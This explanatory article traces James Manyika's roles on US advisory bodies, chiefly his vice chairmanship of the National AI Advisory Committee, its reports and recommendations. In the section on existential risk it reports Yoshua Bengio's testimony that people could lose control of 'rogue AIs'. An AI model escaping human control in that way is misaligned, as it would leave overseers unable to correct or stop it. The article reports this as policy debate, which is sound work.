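# James Manyika's service on US government advisory bodies, including the National AI Advisory Committee

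## How Manyika came to advise the US government on AI, 2011 to 2022

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-American executive at Google who has advised the US government on and off since 2011. His most prominent federal post was vice chair of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the president on AI. He became vice chair in April 2022, about three months after joining Google, which has an interest in how the government treats AI.

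Manyika studied electrical engineering at the University of Zimbabwe and went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. His Oxford degrees, including a doctorate, were in AI and robotics, mathematics and computer science, according to *James Manyika* (Broad Institute, 2022), a biography from the biomedical research centre on whose board he sat. He spent more than 25 years at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, including 13 leading its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. In January 2022 he became Google's senior vice president of technology and society, which McKinsey described as a new position reporting directly to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His role later expanded, and in June 2026 he was senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and Alphabet, according to *James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026), an interview for *Scientific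 American*. He was still a senior vice president that September, according to *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026), a report on his remarks at a conference.

### Earlier public roles

Manyika held four public advisory posts before NAIAC, all of them while he was at McKinsey. Three were federal and one was in California.

| Body | Who appointed him | His role | Years |
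|---|---|---|---|
| National Innovation Advisory Board, Commerce Department | A commerce secretary | Member | From 2011 |
| Global Development Council, White House | President Barack Obama | Vice chair | 2012 to 2017 |
| Digital Economy Board of Advisors, Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker | Member | 2016 to 2017 |
| Future of Work Commission, California | Governor Gavin Newsom | Co-chair | 2019 to 2021 |

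The innovation board, the most obscure of the four, originated in the America COMPETES Act, a federal law on research and competitiveness. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research group that Manyika advised, dated his appointment to 2010 rather than the usual 2011. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation whose AI2050 programme he co-chairs, gives no date for his departure in its biography, *James Manyika*, and neither does the Broad Institute.

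The Global Development Council advised the White House on policy towards developing countries. Obama chose Mohamed El-Erian, then head of the investment firm Pimco, as its chair in December 2012 and Manyika as vice chair. Schmidt Sciences says Manyika served until 2017, while the MIT group says 2016. Obama's presidency ended in January 2017.

California's commission dealt with jobs and pay, subjects much closer to Manyika's research at McKinsey. Newsom named him co-chair in August 2019, alongside the union leader Mary Kay Henry. In March 2021 the commission published a report urging the state to reduce pay inequality and improve working conditions by 2030. *James Manyika*, a biography published by Lever for Change, a charity on whose board he sits, lists the commission as the last of his national and international commissions before NAIAC.

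### The Digital Economy Board and the 2017 resignations

Of the federal bodies, the Digital Economy Board was the closest to Manyika's later work on AI. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker had promised such a board in November 2015 to get private-sector advice on her department's plans for the internet and digital business. She named its 17 members on 29 March 2016, for two-year terms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency through which the board was to send the secretary its recommendations, announced the appointments in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Penny Pritzker Announces Appointees to Inaugural Digital Economy* (2016). The co-chairs were Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The other members included executives from Microsoft, AT&T, YouTube and Lyft, two professors and the head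 of Consumer Reports.

Manyika did not finish his term. In August 2017 a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended in deadly violence. President Donald Trump said a few days later that there were "very fine people on both sides". Baird resigned from the board that Thursday and confirmed it to VICE News, which reported that other members had also left. By its count, this was the third executive-branch advisory council to lose many members in a week. In a letter to the commerce secretary, which VICE News printed, Baird insisted that there must be no equivocation in denouncing bigotry and racism.

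VICE News did not mention Manyika, but Politico named him in a list it compiled at the time from members' own emails. *Digital Economy Board resigns leaving Trump high-and-dry*, an opinion piece written for Digital Journal during the walkout, reproduced the list. The ten names on it include both co-chairs, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and "James Manyika, director of the McKinsey Global Institute". The Markle Foundation also cited Politico, for the figure that more than half of the board's then 15 members had quit.

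Contemporary reporting confirms that Manyika resigned in a protest over Trump's remarks. The reports quote Baird on her reasons but not Manyika on his, so his motive has to be inferred from who resigned with him. He left about seven months before his term was due to end in March 2018.

### What a federal advisory committee can do

The Commerce Department lost advice in the walkout, but it did not lose anyone with the power to decide policy, which members of federal advisory committees generally do not have. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972, governs groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch. These committees can study a question, hear witnesses and vote on recommendations, but officials are free to ignore them. The committees cannot issue rules or spend public money on their proposals.

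In exchange for their access, such committees work in public and under the supervision of a government employee. Each has a charter, a short founding document that sets its task, membership and costs. NAIAC's is the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administers the committee. This charter dates from September 2024, more than two years after Manyika's appointment, and the earlier one may have differed in detail.

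Under its charter, NAIAC functions "solely as an advisory body". A designated federal officer, whom the director of NIST picks from the agency's staff, calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves the agenda, attends throughout, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The chair must be consulted about when to meet but cannot convene the committee alone. The public can watch the committee's meetings, send in comments and, subject to freedom-of-information law, inspect its records.

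Subcommittees have even less freedom, because they report to the full committee and may not advise the president or the commerce secretary directly. The full committee must discuss every recommendation first. The charter puts the committee's running cost at about $750,000 a year, plus the equivalent of two full-time NIST staff, which is small for a body that covers all of federal AI policy.

### How Congress created NAIAC

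The committee owes its existence to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act set up a federal AI programme, the National AI Initiative, with four aims:

- to keep the United States ahead in AI research;
- to lead the world in trustworthy AI;
- to prepare the workforce;
- to coordinate the AI work of civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services.

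It also provided for a National AI Initiative Office in the White House to run the programme. NAIAC's job was to advise that office and the president.

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section requires the commerce secretary to establish the committee in consultation with the White House science office, the departments of defence, energy and state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. It lists 13 topics for advice. Six are about the Initiative itself: whether it is meeting its goals, whether it needs updating, how agencies manage it, how they divide its money, whether its strategic plan is working, and how its resources could improve government operations.

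The other topics are broader and include American competitiveness in AI, the effects of AI on workers, cooperation with allies, legal accountability when AI systems break existing laws, and whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethics, safety and security. Another is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Congress wrote that phrase almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the idea had little place in mainstream politics. However, the phrase is a single clause in a long list, and the section attaches no separate duty to it.

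Congress required the committee's chair to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement to advise on bias (particularly in facial recognition), data security, legal standards, and how police and security agencies could adopt the technology without abusing it.

The committee also had to report its findings to the president and to ten congressional committees, five in each chamber. Congress wanted the first report within a year of 1 January 2021 and further reports at least every three years. The first deadline passed in January 2022, when NAIAC had no members.

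### The April 2022 appointments

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo established the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in late 2021, according to Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board*. Her department had published a call for nominations on 8 September and closed it on 25 October. The committee's *NAIAC Year 1 Report* (2023) records 487 separate nominations received on time, about 18 for every seat the department eventually filled.

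The department announced its choices on 14 April 2022 in *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, a release still available from NIST. The chair was Miriam Vogel, a former Justice Department official who ran EqualAI, a non-profit that works on reducing bias in AI. Manyika was vice chair, and the release listed his affiliation as Google. The other 25 came from technology companies, universities, non-profits and organised labour, and critics later objected that industry had too much weight. One of the 25 was Zoë Baird, who had co-chaired the Digital Economy Board and left it in the same round of departures as Manyika. She resigned from NAIAC in October 2022 to take a job in the Commerce Department, which left 26 members.

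Nominations closed in October 2021, and Manyika moved to Google in January 2022. If he was nominated before the deadline, he was still head of McKinsey's research institute at the time. The Commerce Department knew about the move by April, when it announced his appointment and listed Google as his employer. The department did not explain in the announcement why it chose him as vice chair, but he had already been vice chair of a White House council and had served on two of the department's own boards.

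Members were appointed to three-year terms without pay, though the government could cover their travel. They joined as individual experts, so Manyika did not formally represent Google. Federal conflict-of-interest law applied to them while they served. That same year he joined an advisory board at the State Department, and in 2023 he took on a United Nations role.

### What the vice chair does

The vice chair has less power than the title suggests. Under the 2024 charter, the commerce secretary appoints the chair and vice chair from among the members for up to two years and can change that period at will. The vice chair's two specific functions are to perform the chair's duties when the chair is absent and, if the chair's post falls vacant, to take over until the secretary names a successor. The charter gives the vice chair no additional vote and no authority over the agenda, which the designated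 federal officer controls.

In its first year, the committee divided into five working groups, which gathered information and drafted text for the full committee to debate. They covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, US leadership and competitiveness, and international cooperation. Ordinary members sat on two groups each, while Vogel and Manyika sat on all five by virtue of their offices.

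They were therefore the only two members with a formal place in every group drafting recommendations, including any that concerned Google's business. It is harder to know how much Manyika used that position. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee published membership lists for each group, but these do not show who wrote or argued for a given passage.

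## The committee's first year and its report of May 2023

The committee's working groups spent several months gathering information before they began drafting a report to President Joe Biden, NAIAC (2023). The report is dated May 2023, more than a year after the deadline Congress had set and about six months after the release of ChatGPT made AI front-page news.

### How the members wrote the report

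The committee first met on 4 May 2022 at the Commerce Department. In October it met at Stanford University and heard five panels of outside experts, one on each working group's subject. Members began discussing proposals for the report at their third meeting, in North Carolina in February 2023.

Vogel put the number of meetings at four, not three, at a Washington think tank's event on the draft (transcript in Brookings, *The Future of AI*, 2023). The fourth was a public session on 25 April 2023, when members discussed the draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that sent comments to the committee, also lists that session as the fourth meeting. The committee had received 51 public comments by March 2023, including some from copyright holders, news publishers and a coalition of civil rights groups.

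The members presented the report as the consensus of the full committee, with a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent the complete opinion of every member or of their employers. Some members also contributed personal statements. *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement, asked for a stronger commitment to civil and human rights. Manyika did not contribute a statement. He put his name to the report as a whole, but his view of any particular recommendation is not on record.

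### Why early news stories gave different totals

The final report contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. In April 2023, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave the totals as 13 and 23 because it was counting those in the draft, which it called the committee's inaugural report. In remarks to the members on 25 April, published by NIST (2023), an official looked forward to reading their "final report". The final report is dated May 2023 but was not publicly announced until 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

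The totals rose by one objective and one action after the April draft, but it is not clear which were new. The draft already included advice on NIST's risk framework, agency AI chiefs, a research observatory, labour market data and immigration, according to MeriTalk.

NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), the agency's list of committee papers, classifies the report as a non-decisional document, which means it makes no formal recommendations. The label is odd for a report with 24 recommended actions, but it made little practical difference, since officials could ignore formal recommendations too.

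### The letter to the president

The report opens with a letter to Biden from Vogel and Manyika. The letter is the closest thing in the report to a statement by Manyika, although there is no way to tell who wrote which parts.

They wrote that AI could help with tasks such as addressing climate change and detecting cancer early. But they warned that it was prone to errors and vulnerable to attacks. People could misuse it for cyber intrusions or misinformation, and biased systems could spread discrimination on a large scale. They wrote that governance should begin with agreement on standards and best practices, which would have to work across many jurisdictions.

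Their most specific argument was that governance of an AI system had to start with the good and harm it could do in one specific use, for the audience it was meant to serve. Decisions about whether and how to develop or deploy it should come afterwards. On this view, a model may need little oversight when it drafts advertisements, but it needs much more when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

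Judging AI by its use works well for a system with one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer has to decide whether to train and release it before most of its uses are known. Vogel and Manyika did not address this problem in the letter. Their approach is also fairly favorable to companies that build such models, including Google, because much of the scrutiny falls on whoever uses a model for something risky. But it was a mainstream position in 2023, and the European Union's draft AI law relied on it heavily, so the passage is poor evidence that Manyika was promoting Google's interests.

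The letter also acknowledged that the report left out AI in criminal justice. That topic belonged to the law enforcement subcommittee, whose members the department did not appoint until April 2023.

### What the report covers

The recommendations fall under four themes.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 |
| Workforce and opportunity | 2 | 6 |
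| International cooperation | 4 | 5 |

The committee had five working groups, but its report has no separate theme for the competitiveness group. That group's remit included the coordination of federal AI work, and the report's advice on coordination appears under trustworthy AI, which is partly why that theme is so large.

None of the 24 actions is specifically about generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The members promised to take it up over the next two years. They mentioned existential risks only in passing, for example as one item in a list of research topics.

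The committee's advice would also take longer to carry out than Commerce Secretary Raimondo wanted. At the April meeting she asked for ways to prevent harm "this week, next month, three months, six months", as quoted in Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). The committee mostly recommended new offices, larger budgets and a year-long trial.

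### Evidence that the government listened

The best case for the committee's influence is the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, about five months after the report's date. In a later fact sheet, NAIAC claimed that the order "operationalized" many of its recommendations. The committee gave eight examples, including chief AI officers, a White House AI council, the research computing resource and immigration changes.

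This is the committee's assessment of its own influence, and the order's resemblance to the advice does not establish that the advice led to it. Many of the ideas were not new. The computing proposal came from a federal task force, and the proposal for a multilateral research institute had already appeared in work by Stanford and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body. Members of Congress had tried to create a White House body to coordinate technology policy. Yll Bajraktari, who chaired NAIAC's competitiveness group, had been the security commission's executive director.

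So the White House could have found much of this advice elsewhere. One of the eight examples, partnerships to build foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses), has no obvious counterpart among the 24 actions. Several of the government actions described below came after the committee's report, but there is no direct evidence that any of them happened because of it.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but some of the work it had started continued.

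### A trial of NIST's risk framework

The committee recommended that federal agencies adopt the AI Risk Management Framework, which was then four months old, or something similar. The members wanted the president to order a pilot in which at least three agencies would use the framework and report what they learned within a year. The White House budget office or another suitable body would then review the results and consider whether to extend the pilot to more agencies.

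The committee also wanted the government to promote the framework in the private sector through training, purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding. For instance, the budget office could guide agencies to check that their contractors had adopted the framework or an equivalent. The framework would remain voluntary in law, but companies selling AI to the government could lose federal business if they ignored it.

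Biden's order required the budget office to set minimum practices, based partly on the framework, for government uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety. This approach differed from the proposed pilot. Trump's administration also kept the framework, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it.

The members also asked for more money for NIST's AI work. Congress had authorised over $1 billion for AI at several agencies in fiscal year 2021 but had not provided all of it. The request was reasonable on its merits, since NIST had produced the framework despite the shortage, but NIST also ran the committee.

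### Who should run federal AI policy

The committee thought nobody was clearly in charge of AI policy. The White House's National AI Initiative Office had been without a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence it had only three full-time-equivalent staff on loan from elsewhere in government. Biden had also never appointed a US chief technology officer.

The committee recommended that the president fill both posts and that the office get at least six permanent full-time staff. It then proposed two additions:

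- a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who would coordinate AI strategy across agencies and see that they followed the government's principles for trustworthy AI;
- an Emerging Technology Council of senior White House officials and ten cabinet secretaries, possibly under the vice president, to cover civil rights, the economy and national security together.

These proposals overlap. The committee said it was offering alternative ways to organise the work, and that the council could be permanent or a stopgap until the existing offices were stronger. That gave the White House flexibility but left the president's staff to settle the hardest question, who should have the final say.

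Biden's order created a White House AI Council, chaired by a deputy chief of staff. The committee had proposed a broader council that would cover emerging technology in general and be chaired by the vice president. The council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. The committee's fact sheet does not list a Chief Responsible AI Officer or the six permanent staff among its successes.

The proposal for agencies lasted longer. The committee wanted each agency to have a senior official with the authority to decide whether an AI tool was appropriate and to oversee its use. An agency could appoint a chief AI officer or give the job to an existing technology chief. The defence and health departments already had posts for chief AI officers, according to Nextgov.

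In March 2024, acting on Biden's order, the budget office told agencies in a memo to name chief AI officers within 60 days. Trump's budget office replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept the requirement. The government followed this recommendation more closely and for longer than any of the committee's other main recommendations.

### The missing agency plans

The committee had good evidence that agencies needed someone in charge. A 2019 executive order by Trump had required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for handling AI. Only four of 40 cabinet-level departments and independent regulators had done so: the departments of energy, health and veterans affairs, and the Environmental Protection Agency.

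Agencies had done somewhat better with a 2020 order to publish inventories of their own AI uses, but 13 of the 23 large agencies known to make significant use of AI had not complied.

These figures came from a study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford. Ho was a member of the committee, and the committee thanked Lawrence and Cui in its report for supporting its work. The committee was therefore relying on research by one of its own members rather than on an independent check. However, the report cites the study, and others could repeat its count of published documents.

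### Money for civil rights enforcement

Using AI can break existing discrimination law, for example when a landlord's software unfairly rejects Black and Hispanic applicants. The committee reported that the Justice Department's civil rights division had one attorney assigned to its AI programme. It recommended at least $4.45 million more for the department, in support of a budget request for 24 staff, including 15 attorneys. It also suggested examining whether investigators needed wider powers to demand documents, because people who suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them often cannot see how it works.

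The committee's staffing figure was already out of date. The division had one such attorney in fiscal year 2022, but Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for 2023, according to Nextgov, and the division was now asking for 25. The 16 positions equal the one existing attorney plus the 15 requested, so Congress appears to have met that part of the request before the committee endorsed it, and was not following the committee's advice.

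Policy later moved in the opposite direction when Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, in which a practice harms a protected group and proof of intent isn't required. Cases about algorithms often depend on disparate impact.

### A shared computing resource

Training advanced AI takes computing power and data that most universities, small companies and non-profits cannot afford. In January 2023 a federal task force published a plan for a National AI Research Resource that would give them access to both. NAIAC recommended that the White House carry out the plan with Congress.

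The committee warned against "the further centralization of power within industry" in the attempt to build a national AI cloud. It wanted a range of suppliers that would change over time, and argued that a resource dependent on a few providers of data or computing would fail to deliver its main benefits.

The committee endorsed this warning even though Google and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, had no obvious commercial reason to want it. Manyika and Amazon's Swami Sivasubramanian were both on the committee and in its working group on research. The warning's inclusion is evidence against the idea that industry members controlled the text, but it does not show whether Manyika supported the warning, opposed it or took no part in the discussion.

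Biden's order called for a pilot, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched one in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot had many suppliers, as the committee had wanted, but it relied on contributions from the companies whose power worried the committee. Trump's AI Action Plan supported further development of the resource in 2025, so this project also outlasted the order.

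### Jobs data, immigration and the McKinsey study

The committee found that federal labour statistics were too slow and too broad to show how AI was changing local job markets. It urged the Labor Department to seek more money for timely regional and local data, with strong privacy protections, and to give particular attention to gig workers. The department's Bureau of Labor Statistics had requested $673.4 million for fiscal year 2023, up from $587 million.

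To show why this mattered, the report gives an estimate that in about 60 percent of jobs, at least a third of work activities could be automated by 2030. The estimate comes from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2017), which lists Manyika first among eight authors. The report's footnote credits McKinsey and gives the title but not the authors.

The committee should have told readers that Manyika, its vice chair, had co-written the study. But it called the figure "one of numerous estimates", and the case for better labour data does not depend on it. Manyika had also left McKinsey more than a year earlier. There is no sign of who chose the citation, although he sat in the workforce group.

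On immigration, the committee noted that more than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, as were about two-thirds of the country's AI graduates. The annual limit on H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, was 65,000 plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Some Indian applicants for permanent residence faced waits of decades. The committee recommended lowering barriers but did not propose a new limit or say which rules should change first.

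Biden ordered agencies to make existing visa routes easier for AI experts to use, which was about as much as a president could do without Congress. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, a move away from the committee's advice.

### A multilateral research institute

The most expensive new international proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the NSF would set up with the State Department. It would have at least one physical centre in the United States and connect laboratories and universities in allied countries. The committee suggested nine founding partners, including Britain, Japan and France. It also suggested collaborating with the European Union and giving emerging economies a way to take part.

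The committee wanted Congress to provide at least $60 million over five years, or $12 million a year, which is modest for an institute meant to serve ten or more countries. It believed the NSF could start without a new law. In its fact sheet, the committee credits Biden's order with work on an international framework for AI risks but does not list the institute among the recommendations the order put into effect.

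## The committee's later advice and its inactivity, 2023 to 2026

The members had promised in their first report to take up generative AI next, and they reorganised to do so as the technology spread. They replaced their five working groups with new ones on AI futures, the workforce, education and awareness, international collaboration, and safety, trust and rights. They also met much more often, holding their fifth meeting in June 2023 and their 22nd in September 2024, according to an archived copy of the committee's web page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025).

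The members now wrote short papers on single questions, some only a page or two long. In a May 2024 fact sheet, NAIAC (2024) counted 18 papers with recommendations and more than 70 experts interviewed at 26 public sessions. A nineteenth paper, on field-testing AI tools for police, followed in September. These papers contained the committee's first formal recommendations, since NIST classes the 2023 report as non-decisional.

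Manyika's part in this work is harder to trace than his part in the first year. He and Vogel had sat on all five of the original groups, but NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists neither as a member of the new ones. Manyika may still have attended as vice chair. Several papers include a full list of committee members, including Manyika, and a note that a quorum approved the text. A quorum is less than the whole committee, so his name on a paper does not show that he voted for it.

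### Existential risk

On 3 August 2023 the AI futures group heard from three experts about the long-term risks of AI. One was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped found modern AI. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement*, described risks arriving in stages. Bias and discrimination were already well established. Misuse of AI could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. People could then lose control of AI systems altogether, which Bengio considered a risk to humanity's survival. This might happen in as little as five years, though Bengio stressed that the timing was very uncertain.

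Bengio wanted the United States to talk first with China about shared principles for managing AI, and then bring in other countries. He also proposed a network of non-profit laboratories, funded mostly by democratic governments, to do classified research on defences against "rogue AIs".

The committee published two documents on the subject that October. The longer one, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), discussed bioweapons, cyberattacks, election interference and AI that acts in ways its developers do not understand. It noted that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI was feasible, and argued that many catastrophic risks were extreme versions of familiar ones, such as misuse. It relayed several proposals like Bengio's, including classified research, as suggestions from experts. It mentioned cooperation with countries "beyond the traditional U.S. allies", but not talks with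 China.

The other document, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), is two sentences long. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out consideration of AI's benefits. It gave no reasoning, and members did not sign the statement individually, so the statement is not evidence of Manyika's own view.

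Bengio could have accepted both sentences, since he too wanted governments to deal with bias and expected enormous economic benefits. He and the committee disagreed over priorities. If control could be lost within five years, work on treaties and defences would have to start immediately, because both take years. The committee put more weight on the uncertainty of risks that had not yet appeared. That uncertainty is a fair reason to spend scarce staff time on harms that investigators can already document, but a weaker reason to delay preparing for a harm that nobody could reverse. The committee warned against neglecting present risks but not against neglecting future ones.

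### The AI Safety Institute

In December 2023 the committee recommended that the government set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to improve methods of measuring and evaluating AI systems. The committee noted in its Year-Two report that the White House had since carried out this recommendation.

However, the committee's later paper, *AI Safety* (2024), dates the institute's launch to November 2023, a month before the recommendation. The members may have influenced how NIST developed the institute, but they cannot take credit for the decision to create it.

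The committee also advised on what the institute should study. In March 2024 it held two panels on the meaning of AI safety, and in May it published its conclusions, arguing that safety depends on the people and organisations around a system as well as on the system itself. For example, a model might work as designed and still help a criminal write convincing phishing emails. The committee compared this to the Chernobyl disaster and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, in which human and organisational failures played a part.

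The committee found that evidence on AI safety was limited. Only about two percent of AI research dealt with safety, and 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI tested only what a system could do, not how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The second figure was unflattering to the industry, including Google, and came from researchers at Google DeepMind. One of them, William Isaac, spoke to the committee.

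The members made two recommendations:

- the institute should cover near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and technical and social problems;
- the government should provide substantial funding for research on AI safety, especially on testing that involves people and institutions.

The paper names six contributors, among them employees of Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. Manyika is not one of them.

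The institute later moved away from this broad approach. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's priorities as wider adoption of AI, the international environment for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Bias and effects on society are not on the list. Edwards (2026) reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* that NIST has also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations.

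### Reports of harm after release

In November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot of "adverse event reporting", in which developers, businesses and users would report harm caused by AI systems already in use. Medicine has long had such schemes. The committee recommended the pilot because tests before release cannot reveal everything that will go wrong once millions of people use an AI system. Many similar reports can alert a regulator to a fault that no individual user could have identified.

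The committee had already proposed a related body in October 2023, a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to monitor risks and work with companies and academics.

The federal government does not appear to have started the pilot. In June 2025, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still argued for one. It argued that such a system could start small and would not necessarily need a new agency or much new money. That September, California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, a narrower duty than the committee had in mind.

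Federal interest in incident reporting has continued. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on it and published the slides as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. But participants were still discussing how reporting might work, two and a half years after the committee had asked for a trial.

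### Police AI in the federal inventory

The committee had more success, possibly through luck, with the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. Its first report had criticised agencies for failing to produce them. In February 2024 its law enforcement subcommittee addressed the exceptions that allowed agencies to leave some uses out.

The clearest example was the Justice Department's 2022 inventory, a single page that listed one use of AI, an FBI system for sorting crime tips. It did not mention facial recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, still found that the department had complied with the rules, because it had classed the missing programmes as "sensitive". No outside body had to approve that decision, according to NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’*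 (2024).

The subcommittee wanted agencies to start with a strong presumption of disclosure. They could withhold information that would substantially undermine an investigation or endanger someone, but not the mere existence of a tool. An agency's chief AI officer would have to approve each exclusion. Farhang Heydari, a law professor on the subcommittee, told the trade publication FedScoop that he found it hard to believe that mentioning facial recognition was sensitive, since most people would guess that police used it (*AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*, 2024).

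The other exception covered AI in "common commercial products", such as word processors and map software. But police can also buy facial recognition and licence plate readers on the open market, and could build a predictive model in Microsoft Excel. In NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024), the subcommittee argued that whether a tool goes in the inventory should depend on its purpose. An agency could leave out a word processor used for letters, but would have to list any product that affected people's rights or safety.

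The subcommittee included the head of AI at Palantir, which sells data software to police, and an executive of Rank One Computing, a facial recognition company. Its members voted unanimously for edits to the two proposals, even though fuller inventories could draw attention to products like those of the two companies.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then changed the rules in much the way the subcommittee had asked. A draft of its 2024 guidance had excluded off-the-shelf products used for routine tasks. FedScoop reported that the final version dropped that exclusion and kept only two others, for research and development and for national security and intelligence. In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they were unsure whether to report a use.

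The timing is consistent with the committee having influenced this decision, but others were pressing for the same thing. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had objected to blanket secrecy in a December 2023 comment to OMB, and the subcommittee cited that comment.

The Trump administration has partly relaxed the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies consolidate entries for many off-the-shelf tools, because OMB considers individual entries impracticable, but agencies still cannot omit such tools entirely. The FBI's entries nonetheless rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, including 27 for law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. It is unclear how much of the increase came from better disclosure and how much from greater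 use of AI.

### Manyika's other advisory roles

During these years, Manyika also sat on the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board, a group of outsiders who advise the secretary of state. From 2023 he co-chaired the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI with Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister for AI. Both roles and his seat on the committee overlapped with his job at Google.

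The UN body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its seven recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a network to help poorer countries develop AI skills. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments had negotiated over both ideas in the meantime, but the link between advice and action was still closer than the committee could show for most of its papers.

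In 2026 Manyika also took a role on a commission for AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency. In October of that year he called for regulation of AI in his own name, whereas the committee's papers contain no positions attributed to him individually. But his listed term on the committee had ended about 18 months earlier, so the call is poor evidence of what he had argued for there.

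### Advice for the second Trump administration

Committee members discussed and approved the draft of their last known report at an online meeting on 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office. They wrote it for Trump, who had just revoked the executive order the committee was proudest of influencing.

NAIAC (2025) made proposals in ten areas: the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small businesses and non-profits, governance, law enforcement, and "AI for the American people". The last meant projects with public benefits but too little profit to attract private companies.

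The members tried hard to make their advice welcome. They used footnotes to link their priorities to executive orders from Trump's first term, and they emphasised American competitiveness. They also wrongly credited Trump with signing the Initiative Act in December 2019. It became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over his veto.

Much of the committee's advice repeated earlier requests for a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office, a multilateral research institute, a national AI literacy campaign and a task force to help small organisations adopt AI. The committee also asked for a larger budget for the AI Safety Institute, which had about $10 million, while venture capitalists had invested about $290 billion in AI over five years. On law enforcement, it proposed a White House task force to combat AI-driven scams, stalking and fake nude images.

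The draft also drew on the UN report that Manyika had co-chaired. The committee cited it to support common approaches to risk management, called its scientific panel complementary to the proposed research institute, and endorsed a network to develop AI skills worldwide. The passages citing the report do not mention Manyika's role in it. The committee should have told readers that its vice chair had helped produce this evidence, as it should have with the McKinsey estimate in the first report.

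Vogel called the recommendations "the start of a dialog" with the administration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), but there is little sign that one followed. The committee had suggested using the Paris AI summit in February to announce AI projects for the public good and perhaps to propose the skills network. Vice President JD Vance instead used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The administration later promoted AI education, but many others had also recommended that.

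### The committee since January 2025

The January meeting appears to have been the committee's last. Its agenda (NAIAC, 2025) set aside 50 minutes for the report and five for Vogel's closing remarks. By then some links on the committee's page, including one to the members' biographies, led to the White House website. NIST's list of committee papers now relies on Internet Archive copies, and one paper on workers is available only by email.

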